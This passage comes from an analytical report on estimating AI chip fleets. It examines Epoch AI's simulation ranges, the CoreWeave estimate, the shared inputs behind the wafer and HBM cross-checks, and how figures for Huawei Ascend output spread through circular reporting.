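The two prices then have approximately the desired rank correlation, meaning the correlation between their positions in order of size. Rank correlation suits skewed inputs because it doesn't change when you take logarithms or apply any other transformation that preserves order. The method also works when an input is a list of draws from somebody else's model, with no formula for its distribution. But a single rank correlation for each pair doesn't determine how often both inputs are extreme at once. With normally distributed helper columns, joint extremes behave much as they do under the Gaussian copula.

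#### Copulas and joint extremes

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If F₁(x) is the probability that the first input is below x, and F₂(y) the probability that the second is below y, then the copula C gives the probability that both are:

probability that both are below = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

In a simulation, the copula produces a percentile for each input, and the analyst looks up the value at that percentile in the input's own distribution. The 90th percentile of the Hopper price, for example, is about $31,100. The analyst can therefore choose the dependence between inputs without changing the individual price ranges.

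The Gaussian copula takes its percentiles from correlated normal draws. The t copula starts from the same draws but divides all of them by one random number in each repetition. When that number is small, the errors become large together. The table shows how often a second error is above a given percentile when the first is, with the correlation parameter set to 0.5.

| Dependence | Both above the 95th percentile | Both above the 99th percentile |
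|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 1% |
| Gaussian copula | 24% | 13% |
| t copula with 4 degrees of freedom | 34% | 29% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the link between the two errors fades as they get more extreme. That assumption is questionable if both prices come from an analyst firm that is usually close but occasionally far off, because its large misses will affect both prices. The t copula fits that case better. Reusing a single draw for both errors creates the strongest link, since they are then always extreme together.

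The choice of copula generally has a modest effect on a 90% interval. It matters much more for a claim about rare cases, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that a chip stock is 50% larger than the estimate. Chip companies have disclosed far too few unit counts to show which copula is right, so such a claim depends mostly on which one the analyst assumes.

### When the formula is enough

The formula is enough when a calculation consists of sums, products and quotients with modest uncertainties, as in the Hopper example. It is also useful for checking a simulation's code. If the simulated range for a total matches the formula's answer for independent errors, the code is drawing the inputs separately, even if they were meant to share errors.

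Simulation is needed when an input could take one of several quite different values. Epoch AI treats it as certain that SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI, had 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that part of another cluster, up to 278,000 H100-equivalents, was also running, and adds some rented capacity. Its estimate has a median of 635,000 and a range of 587,000 to 787,000. A symmetric range with the same top would have to start at 483,000, well below the 554,000 that Epoch treats as certain.

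Simulation also helps when an uncertain delay affects several quantities at once. In Epoch's models, a longer delay between sale and installation means fewer chips in operation and an older mix. Drawing the delay once in each run and using it to calculate both quantities preserves the correlation between them.

### Epoch's CoreWeave estimate

CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out AI chips, mostly Nvidia's. It reported having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips added from the additional 490 megawatts.

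The chips and megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2024 imply 1,472 watts per Hopper, including its share of servers and other computing equipment. For the newer chips, Epoch multiplied the usual server's power rating by 1.14 to cover other equipment, which gave 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 per B300. It assumed that CoreWeave bought these chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's customers outside China generally.

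Epoch ran 10,000 draws with three sources of uncertainty: Nvidia's sales of each chip in each quarter, the delay between purchase and installation, and the share of a B200's or B300's power that goes to the chip itself. The median was 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

That range extends only about 3 percent either way, while most of Epoch's ranges extend by a factor of 1.5. Some of the precision is justified, because Nvidia's sales enter the calculation only as proportions, so an error that inflates every chip's sales by the same factor cancels out. But the simulation kept several uncertain quantities fixed. The range for the chips added in 2025 is 48,000 H100-equivalents wide and the range for the whole fleet is 47,000 wide, so the older chips evidently added no uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that CoreWeave's megawatts refer to computing equipment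 alone and that its purchases matched the general sales mix.

Epoch AI's later estimate of the computing capacity OpenAI uses also starts from megawatts but lets more of these inputs vary. It includes a 10% chance that the reported power covers whole buildings, including cooling, and gives the 1.14 factor a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35. The estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The top of that range is 1.75 times the bottom, compared with 1.06 times for CoreWeave.

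CoreWeave's range should be narrower than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's power figures are rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. CoreWeave's 2024 figures also imply a factor of about 1.15 for Hopper servers, close to Epoch's 1.14. They are much weaker evidence about Blackwell servers, which draw more power and have a different design. If CoreWeave's fleet matched Epoch's sales mix, its Blackwell chips amounted to roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents. Varying the factor from 1.00 to 1.35 for those chips alone would move the total from about 850,000 to 710,000 H100-equivalents, a range three times as wide as the published one.

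Epoch AI checked the result against Stargate Abilene, a large data centre in Texas used by OpenAI. Epoch estimates that Abilene had 510,000 H100-equivalents and 590 megawatts, or 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000. Epoch considers this in line with its estimate, and a 6 percent difference is small for such a rough check. But 734,000 is outside the 90% interval, which leaves only a 5 percent chance of a value below 758,000.

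The check is not independent either. The 1.14 factor comes from the methodology of Epoch's data-centre tracker, which also supplies the Abilene figures. If the tracker's assumption about how much power servers need is wrong, the estimate and the check could be wrong in the same direction and still agree.

The two figures may also be close partly by chance. Abilene uses Blackwell chips, while at least 40 percent of CoreWeave's power goes to Hoppers, which do less computing per watt. Abilene should have far more H100-equivalents per megawatt than CoreWeave, but Epoch's figures give it only 864, compared with CoreWeave's 919. The Abilene figures imply about 2,900 watts per Blackwell, well above the 2,080 to 2,258 watts in the CoreWeave estimate. Perhaps Abilene had power that its chips weren't using yet, in which case the ratio is weak evidence about CoreWeave. If Blackwells really need 2,900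 watts each, CoreWeave had only about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch also checks its chip count against revenue. The count implies that CoreWeave earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion, which suggests that the estimated fleet size is roughly right. However, the calculation assumes that customers were renting 80 percent of the capacity, and assuming 70 or 90 percent would lower or raise the implied revenue by about $600 million. The check therefore can't be used to distinguish a fleet of 781,000 from one of 710,000.

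### What a simulated range covers

A simulated 90% interval covers only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model. It would contain the true value nine times in ten if the calculation, the input ranges and the correlations were all correct. The simulation treats anything the analyst holds fixed as certain, however doubtful it is, so readers can learn more from the list of fixed inputs than from the number of draws.

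The range also doesn't account for mistakes in the data and code. Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave combines 249,000 older chips, about 247,000 deployed in 2025, and 79,000 for chips bought but not yet installed. It gives the total as 520,000, with a range of 507,000 to 534,000, but the three numbers add up to 575,000. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported a bug that had made its Nvidia code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the chip counts. In April, it found that its ownership database had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

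## Separate methods that use the same inputs

Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's fleet and its check against the Abilene data centre used different calculations but the same assumption about server power, so an error in that assumption could affect both. Estimates of the world's AI chips can have the same problem. They can be based on revenue, packaging or memory, but similar answers from these three methods are not independent confirmations if the methods share inputs.

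Two estimates have independent methods if they use different calculations, and independent sources if their inputs come from different original observers. Suppose two analysts both divide Nvidia's revenue by a price per chip, which one learned from a buyer and the other from a reseller. Their sources for the price are independent, but their method is the same. If the revenue includes software sales that neither subtracted, both counts are too high.

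Suppose one analyst estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by price, and another by multiplying packaging wafers by chips per wafer, but the price and the wafer figure come from the same research firm. If that firm overestimates how many chips Nvidia makes, it may publish a price that is too low and a wafer figure that is too high, because it adjusts its own numbers until they are consistent. The two counts then agree even though both are too high.

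The argument that the three routes confirm one another has four premises:

1. Revenue, packaging and memory each produce a separate count of chips.
2. The counts take their inputs from different sources.
3. The counts agree.
4. Wrong counts would be unlikely to agree.

Epoch AI's component model is a good test case for them because it combines all three routes and Epoch documents most of the inputs.

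### From chips to wafers and memory

Epoch AI launched the model in May 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The model estimates how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

The model starts with the chip counts in Epoch AI's sales database, which are based on revenue for every designer except Amazon. TSMC packages a chip some weeks before it is sold, so Epoch assigns two-thirds of each quarter's packaging and memory demand to the previous quarter. If a company sold 900,000 chips in the second quarter, the model assigns the packaging of 600,000 of them to the first.

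Epoch then adds chips that the designers had made but not sold. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost. Epoch attributes 70 to 80 percent of this to AI chips and divides the finished and half-finished part by an estimated production cost per chip. It does the same with the $1.9 billion of H20 chips that Nvidia wrote off after the United States restricted their export in April 2025, which gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

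Two formulas convert a number of chips into demand for packaging and memory. The example uses one million B300s, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Its values of 16 packages per wafer, 95 percent yield and $13 per gigabyte are only illustrative.

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95) ≈ 65,800 wafers

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

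1,000,000 × 288 × $13 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $3.9 billion

The formula for logic wafers is like the one for CoWoS, with an extra factor for the dies that fail testing before packaging.

On the supply side, Epoch estimates logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, as described earlier. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch uses analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth between them. The midpoints are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, which gives an average of about 53,750 a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. For HBM, Epoch uses the market's dollar value, about $35 billion in 2025.

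By these estimates, the four designers used about 87 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced logic wafers.

### Packaging demand is not a second count

The model puts Nvidia's packaging demand in 2025 at 377,000 CoWoS wafers. Most of that figure is Epoch's revenue-based chip count converted into wafers, and the rest is inventory. None of it comes from a direct count of wafers. If the chip price in the sales database is 10 percent too high, the count of chips sold is 9 percent too low, and so is the number of wafers they needed. The same error affects the memory estimate. The routes in this model therefore share one chip count instead of each producing its own.

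A separate packaging count would work in the other direction, from factory capacity to chips. The bank JP Morgan made one in 2023. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, the bank estimated that TSMC would make 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s that year and have enough capacity for 4.1 to 4.2 million in 2024. Such a count can contradict the revenue method. Epoch's sales table has only 2.67 million Hoppers for 2024, or about 3.7 million with the roughly one million H20s that analysts estimated. Much of the gap may be ordinary error, since JP Morgan was forecasting a year ahead.

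Epoch's estimate of packaging demand is still useful as a consistency test. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the sales estimates as one purpose of the model. If a chip count implied more wafers than TSMC could process, or far more than other analysts thought the designer had bought, something would be wrong. How strongly passing this test supports the chip count depends on where the capacity and purchase figures come from.

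### The cross-checks

JP Morgan's estimates allow the most comparisons. All figures are CoWoS wafers.

| Designer and year | Component model | JP Morgan | Model compared with JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 3% lower |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 9% higher |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 6% higher |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 27% lower |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 16% lower |

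JP Morgan's Google figures cover everything that Broadcom had packaged, which may include chips for Meta and others, so they should be somewhat higher than estimates for Google alone. Global Semi Research estimated about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch's estimate. But published estimates range from 80,000 to 96,000, so any figure near that range would have been close to one of them.

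For memory, Epoch AI compares its estimates of each designer's share of the 2025 market with TrendForce's. Epoch estimates 69 percent for Nvidia (TrendForce has 68), 7 percent for AMD (10), 8 percent for Google (9) and 6 percent for Amazon (8).

Epoch AI introduces these comparisons by writing, "Strong convergence across independently derived estimates increases confidence in the results." In the model's FAQ, it expresses "a fair amount of confidence" in the annual figures for the same reason, and names JP Morgan, SemiWiki, TrendForce, Global Semi Research and GFHK as the cross-checks.

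The list doesn't include Morgan Stanley, whose forecast agrees less well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports that the bank expected Nvidia to use 535,000 wafers in 2025. It isn't clear whether these are logic or packaging wafers, but the forecast is much higher than Epoch's figures either way. In Epoch's model, Nvidia uses roughly 280,000 logic wafers and 377,000 packaging wafers. The forecast dates from February 2025 and may cover chips that Epoch leaves out, but it makes the agreement look less complete.

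### Who supplied the inputs

Epoch uses SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, on both sides of the comparison. It cites the site for CoWoS capacity at the end of each year from 2023 to 2026, and also as a check on the designers' shares of that capacity. Nenni's forum post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which reproduces an issue of the newsletter SEMI Vision, gives both sets of figures. In the post, capacity reaches 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month in 2025, with Nvidia taking 63 percent, Broadcom 13 percent and AMD 8 percent.

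Epoch divides its estimates of wafer demand by that capacity to get shares of 59 percent for Nvidia, 13 percent for Google and 8.6 percent for AMD. If SEMI Vision also divided each customer's wafers by its own capacity figure, an error in the capacity would distort both sets of shares in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. Also, the post's 13 percent is for all of Broadcom, not just Google.

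The post's figures for 2025 were also forecasts. They were circulating by 3 January 2025, when SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) repeated them as "industry insights". Agreement between these figures and Epoch's estimate is weaker evidence than agreement with a later measurement, because the figures are what one newsletter expected before the year began.

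SemiMedia also reports a higher capacity forecast from TrendForce, of 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. That forecast would put TSMC's capacity for the year at about 690,000 wafers and reduce Nvidia's share from 59 to 55 percent, without changing the number of chips.

The estimate of memory supply comes mainly from one vendor. In its *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron, one of the three main makers of HBM, raised its estimate of the 2025 market to "over $35 billion". This was a forecast made in March, and Micron has an interest in describing its market as large. Epoch treats a Goldman Sachs estimate of $36 billion as corroboration. TrendForce describes the Goldman figure as a 1 percent increase on the bank's previous forecast, which would have been about $35.6 billion. The Korea Times' *Memory winter looms again debate stirs over SK hynix's stock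 price drop* (2025) covered the Goldman report in July, four months after Micron's statement. Goldman presumably has its own model of the memory makers, but industry analysts also listen to companies' earnings calls, so the two estimates are probably not fully independent.

Micron's statements also help determine how the supply is spread over the year. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported that HBM revenue had grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter, to roughly $1.5 billion. Epoch estimates total HBM revenue by dividing figures like this by the company's market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint. If Micron had a fifth of the market, the total would be $7.5 billion. For other quarters, Epoch does the same with the revenue of SK hynix, the largest HBM maker. It then checks the quarterly figures against the annual total, which also comes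 from Micron.

TrendForce may calculate memory shares in much the same way as Epoch. The contents list of TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) describes the distribution of HBM demand among chip makers as "Based on Chip Shipments". If TrendForce multiplies each designer's shipments by the memory in each chip, it repeats Epoch's calculation with its own chip counts. Comparing the results then tests whether the two sets of chip counts are similar, and both sets may have started from Nvidia's guidance.

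JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so nobody outside the bank can say how independent its figures are. The 27 percent gap between the two estimates for Google is mildly reassuring, because they would not differ that much if all their inputs were the same.

The revenue method also shares sources with the others. Epoch AI takes some of its evidence on Nvidia's prices from SemiAnalysis, and checks its estimate of the 3-nanometre wafer supply against SemiAnalysis's figures. Amazon disclosed a total for Trainium2 but no quarterly sales, so Epoch spreads the total over time partly using SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many chips were packaged. The resulting figures for Amazon's quarterly packaging demand therefore depend partly on packaging estimates.

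The table lists where each input enters. "Through the count" means that the input affects the test because it affects the number of chips.

| Input | Revenue route | Packaging test | Memory test | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue and vendor guidance | Directly | Through the count | Through the count | All three |
| Analysts' chip prices | Directly | Through the count | Through the count | All three |
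| HBM price per gigabyte | TPU prices, some evidence on Nvidia prices | Through the count and inventory | Directly | All three |
| Logic wafer prices and die yields | TPU prices | Through the count and inventory | Through the count and inventory | All three |
| Packaging yield | TPU prices | Directly | Directly | All three |
| Nvidia and AMD inventory | No | Directly | Directly | Packaging and memory |
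| CoWoS capacity | No | Supply side | No | None |
| HBM market size | No | No | Supply side | None |

The two supply figures are the only inputs not shared between tests. They are all that the tests add to the revenue method, and both come from forecasts by a few analysts and one vendor.

### Following the HBM price

The calculations use the price of HBM per gigabyte in at least four places. Epoch AI uses it to estimate what a TPU costs to make, and from that what Google pays for one. It also uses it as evidence for the price of some Nvidia chips. A B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than a B200, which costs Nvidia an extra $1,500 at $15 per gigabyte. With a profit margin of 75 percent, that would raise the selling price by $6,000. In the component model, the HBM price affects the production cost that Epoch uses to count unsold chips. The model also uses the HBM price to convert demand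 from gigabytes into dollars, for comparison with the market's value.

An error of 10 percent in this price is quite possible. The Korea Times reports that Goldman Sachs expected HBM to fall by 10 percent to $11.90 per gigabyte in 2026, which implies a price of about $13.20 in 2025. The B300 calculation uses $15, which is 13 percent higher than that. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63 percent of component costs in late 2025, with a range of 60 to 67 percent when only the HBM cost varies. That range corresponds to an HBM cost from about 12 percent below the central figure to 19 percent above it.

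Suppose the HBM price that Epoch uses is 10 percent too high everywhere. For most Nvidia sales, the chip count doesn't change, because it comes from revenue and the market prices of chips, but the estimated spending on HBM is 10 percent too high.

TPUs are different. HBM makes up about 60 percent of component costs, so the estimated cost of a TPU rises by 6 percent. At a given profit margin its price also rises by 6 percent, and dividing Google's spending by that price gives 5.7 percent too few TPUs:

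1 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.943

Each of those TPUs appears to contain memory worth 10 percent more than it really is. The two errors largely cancel in the spending on HBM:

1.10 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.038

The calculation is the same for chips that Epoch counts by dividing inventory by production cost. For the B300, the error would add $600 to a price of about $43,000 if Epoch relied on the memory calculation alone. Epoch also had access to reported server prices, so the effect is probably smaller than the table shows.

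| How Epoch counts the chips | Error in chips and CoWoS wafers | Error in HBM spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sales, price from market reports | 0% | +10% |
| B300 sales, price from memory cost | −1.4% | +8.5% |
| TPU sales, price from production cost | −5.7% | +3.8% |
| Unsold chips, number from production cost | −5.7% | +3.8% |

In each column, the errors all have the same sign or are zero, so they accumulate when Epoch adds up demand across designers. Total packaging demand is too low and total memory demand is too high. The packaging test would suggest that TSMC had room for more chips, while the memory test would suggest that there was hardly enough HBM for the chips already counted. Someone might attribute the difference to a memory shortage when a wrong price caused part of it.

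The error cancels in comparisons between designers that buy the same kind of memory and whose chips Epoch counts in the same way. If the estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's memory spending are both 10 percent too high, the ratio between them is still right. But each designer's estimated share of the world market would still be too high, because Micron's $35 billion figure doesn't depend on Epoch's price per gigabyte. With a price 10 percent lower, Nvidia's share would fall from 69 to about 63 percent. The close match with TrendForce's 68 percent is weak evidence that the chip count is right to within 10 percent, since an error in the price could offset an error in the count.

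Ignoring these links can also make a range too wide. For an annual version of the model, Epoch AI describes "sampling each parameter independently", including the HBM price. Suppose the only uncertainty were a 10 percent standard deviation in that price. If a simulation drew the TPU count and the HBM price separately, the standard deviation of Google's HBM spending would be about 11.5 percent, because the formula for independent errors combines 10 percent for the price with 5.7 percent for the count. Using the same price draw to calculate both the count and the spending would give about 4 percent.

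The HBM price is also likely to change. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling for nearly the same price as ordinary memory, although it costs about three times as much to make, and expected that to change. Anyone who extends these estimates through 2026 will need to update the HBM price in all four places. Updating only some of them would make the methods disagree for reasons unrelated to the number of chips.

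### What the tests can rule out

The tests still have some value. TSMC cannot package more wafers than its equipment allows, regardless of what Nvidia tells investors, and this limits how many chips the estimates could have missed.

The four designers' estimated demand of 645,000 wafers left about 84,000 unused or for other customers in 2025. If Nvidia had used all of those, it would have made about 22 percent more chips than Epoch estimates. Making twice Epoch's estimate would have taken 377,000 extra wafers, but only about 129,000 would have been available at TSMC even under TrendForce's higher capacity forecast. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expected two other packaging companies, ASE and Amkor, to reach a combined 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A full year at that rate would add 204,000, which is still not enough. Nvidia's output therefore cannot have been double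 the estimate unless the estimated number of packages per wafer is also badly wrong.

Memory appears to give a tighter limit, but that limit depends on the price of HBM. At Epoch's price, about 10 percent of the 2025 supply was left over, enough for Nvidia to have made 14 percent more chips. If that price is 10 percent too high, the $35 billion spent on HBM bought more gigabytes than estimated, and Nvidia could have made up to about 29 percent more chips.

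Epoch AI calculates that the four designers' demand had about a zero chance of exceeding the entire 2025 supply of CoWoS and a 5 percent chance of exceeding that of HBM. Since demand cannot really exceed supply, an analyst could discard the simulation runs in which it does. That would lower the top of the range for chip counts, though the reduction would be only as reliable as the supply figures. The comparison is less reliable for single quarters. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated demand was 99 percent of CoWoS capacity, and moving a few weeks of production into a neighbouring quarter could push it above capacity.

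A capacity limit alone cannot show whether an estimate is too high, because factories can stand idle. But Epoch AI notes that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025. If Nvidia had made only half as many chips as estimated, the four designers would have used 58 percent of capacity, which is hard to reconcile with his statements.

Two estimates that are wrong for unrelated reasons will seldom land within a few percent of each other, so agreement is evidence against some errors. AMD doesn't report most of its AI chip revenue separately, and Epoch's range for the share of AMD's inventory that belongs to AI chips runs from 15 to 70 percent. Epoch's AMD estimate could easily have been far from JP Morgan's, yet it was within 10 percent in both years. Unless JP Morgan used the same revenue and price assumptions, this is decent evidence against a large mistake in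 Epoch's handling of AMD. It is much weaker evidence against an error in a figure that both took from AMD.

Estimates of the packaging limit will need data on other companies too, because TSMC no longer does all the packaging. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026, of which TSMC would make about 510,000. An analyst who used TSMC's capacity alone as the limit would miss the other 85,000, or about one in seven.

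## One claim repeated by many sources

Epoch AI documents its inputs, so a careful reader can find most of those its methods share. Shared sources are harder to find for estimates of Huawei's output. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes, so most public figures come from unnamed insiders, government officials or a few analyst firms. News sites repeat those figures, which can make one claim look like several.

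Circular reporting happens when several outlets repeat one original claim and someone counts the repetitions as separate confirmations. In the strictest sense, the claim returns to the person who started it, for example when an official leaks a number to a newspaper and later cites the newspaper as support. A citation cascade is a chain in which each author cites the previous one instead of the evidence. Authors often drop caveats along the way, which makes the claim sound more certain.

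Sources can also agree for better reasons. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the second source would have published if the first had made a mistake. Suppose Huawei made 700,000 chips, but the first analyst miscounts and publishes 500,000. A second analyst who has surveyed buyers still publishes 700,000, so when these two agree, their agreement is evidence for the figure. Someone who copies the first analyst publishes 500,000, which adds no information about Huawei. An analyst who imitates others has their own evidence but moves toward the published figure, perhaps because being wrong is less risky when others are wrong too. They might publish 600,000, which still contains some information about Huawei.

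### From one newspaper report to six

In February 2025 the *Financial Times* published figures for two Ascend chips, the 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. It reported that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024, and planned to make 300,000 and 100,000 of them in 2025. The claim then spread as follows:

1. Industry insiders, whom the newspaper did not name, gave it the figures.
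2. The research firm's news service repeated them in TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025).
3. The technology site Wccftech also picked up the report. There Zuhair, in *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, turned the 100,000 910Cs into "over 100,000".
4. TechPowerUp (2025) published the plan too, and listed the *Financial Times*, Wccftech and TrendForce as its sources.
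5. At DIGITIMES, Tsai and Li retold the newspaper's report.
6. The Manila Times (2025) republished the DIGITIMES article.

The same plan for Huawei's 2025 output now appears in the *Financial Times* and in five other places, all of which credit the *Financial Times*. If an analyst enters the figures in a spreadsheet that records the outlet but not the origin, it will show six estimates of about 400,000 chips with almost no spread, even though all six come from the same conversations.

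Claims can also change when they are repeated, which makes copies harder to recognise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei, which CSIS calculated was enough for 1 million 910Cs. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, called the dies chips. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* appears to cover the same CSIS report but gives a much lower number, presumably after allowing for chips that fail in packaging. Someone who read only the headlines would think the two sources disagreed by a factor of nearly three.

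An assumption can turn into an estimate in the same way. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 910Cs in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates. He chose a high figure because he wanted to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even under generous assumptions. The Wire China later described the figure as "at the high end of several estimates".

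McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 805,000 for that year. It also estimates that China could make enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. McGuire may have relied on a different SemiAnalysis publication, or the 2026 forecast may have been misdated to 2025. Either way, a reader relying on his article would have a number about a third as large as the firm's own, and would think that SemiAnalysis roughly agreed with the US government.

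### Who estimated Huawei's output

Epoch AI found four estimates of 910B production in 2024. The Chinese outlet 36kr reported about 400,000, SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both gave 450,000, and the *Financial Times* gave 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis also estimated 910C production, at about 50,000.

Three of the four estimates agree, but the public record doesn't show whether they were made independently. Epoch AI notes that it knows the other analysts' figures only from media reports, without the reasoning behind them. SemiAnalysis also lowered its estimate for 2024 to 450,000 910Bs, the figure Bernstein also ended up with. The firm's Dylan Patel had earlier forecast about 550,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei already has a new chip to rival Nvidia's AI GPUs*. Both firms may have learned the same facts, one may have followed the other, or the match may be a coincidence.

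Patel and colleagues count both chips with dies from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, and chips with TSMC dies, which Huawei obtained in violation of US export controls. The *Financial Times*'s insiders may have counted only the chips with SMIC dies, in which case 200,000 and 450,000 could both be right.

The estimates for 2025 differ more. Secretary Howard Lutnick was the first to use the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler then gave it to a House subcommittee, Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Both men worked for the same department, so this is almost certainly one estimate. Kessler described it as the most that Huawei could make, but McGuire's article gives it as the number that China would make.

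Epoch's explanation, that the department left out chips with foreign parts, is plausible but doesn't quite match the department's number. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's main memory maker, had shipped little HBM, so a count of chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese memory should have been close to zero. A count of all chips with Chinese dies could have been well above 200,000, because they thought SMIC needed only a small part of its capacity to make over a million Ascend dies. They called the department's number "significantly off the mark".

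At the other extreme, according to TrendForce, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 chips to customers such as ByteDance and state telecom companies. The bank Mizuho estimated over 700,000 in a note about Nvidia, which Saleem described for Wccftech in *Mizuho*. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) then cited Wccftech but left out "over".

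Bloomberg's figures came from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Its story, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reported that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and use up to 1 million dies across the Ascend line. The 910Cs would need 600,000 of those dies, leaving up to 400,000 for single-die chips such as the 910B. The total could therefore be as high as 700,000 chips, close to Bernstein's and Mizuho's estimates. A reader who saw only the 300,000 figure would have placed Bloomberg nearer to the Commerce Department. The same page carries a comment by analysts at Bloomberg's research arm, who call the story an "unconfirmed report" by Bloomberg News. If another outlet cited those analysts, Bloomberg would appear twice among the sources.

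The table converts the estimates into H100-equivalents at about 0.34 per 910B and 0.78 per 910C, the midpoints of the specifications that Epoch uses.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | – | – | over 800,000 | depends on mix |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
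| Mizuho | – | – | over 700,000 | depends on mix |
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 370,000 |
| *Financial Times* (plan) | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 180,000 |
| Commerce Department | – | – | at most 200,000 | at most 160,000 |

Forecasts in dies are easy to misread as forecasts in chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a JP Morgan forecast of 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei, counted as equivalents of 700 square millimetres. If each equivalent is one Ascend die, that is only enough for about 300,000 910Cs, which use two dies each. Estimates of what Huawei could make also differ from estimates of what it shipped. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number of dies TSMC supplied at 2.9 million, enough for 1.85 million chips over 2024 and 2025. The firm's later shipment estimates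 for those two years total only 1.31 million.

### What later figures show

The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments in China at about 812,000, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). This is within 1 percent of SemiAnalysis's 805,000, so the two figures appear to confirm each other.

IDC, however, seems to count more kinds of chip. By its count, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025. Epoch AI puts sales of the H20, Nvidia's main chip for that market, at $4.6 billion that spring, before the United States restricted it. At Epoch's price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, that is 350,000 to 460,000 chips. Most of the 2.2 million must therefore have been other products or reached China by other routes. IDC's Huawei total may likewise include Ascend chips weaker than the 910 series. DIGITIMES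 expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 for 2025, whereas IDC counts 1.65 million Chinese cards, so the choice of which chips to include can nearly double the count.

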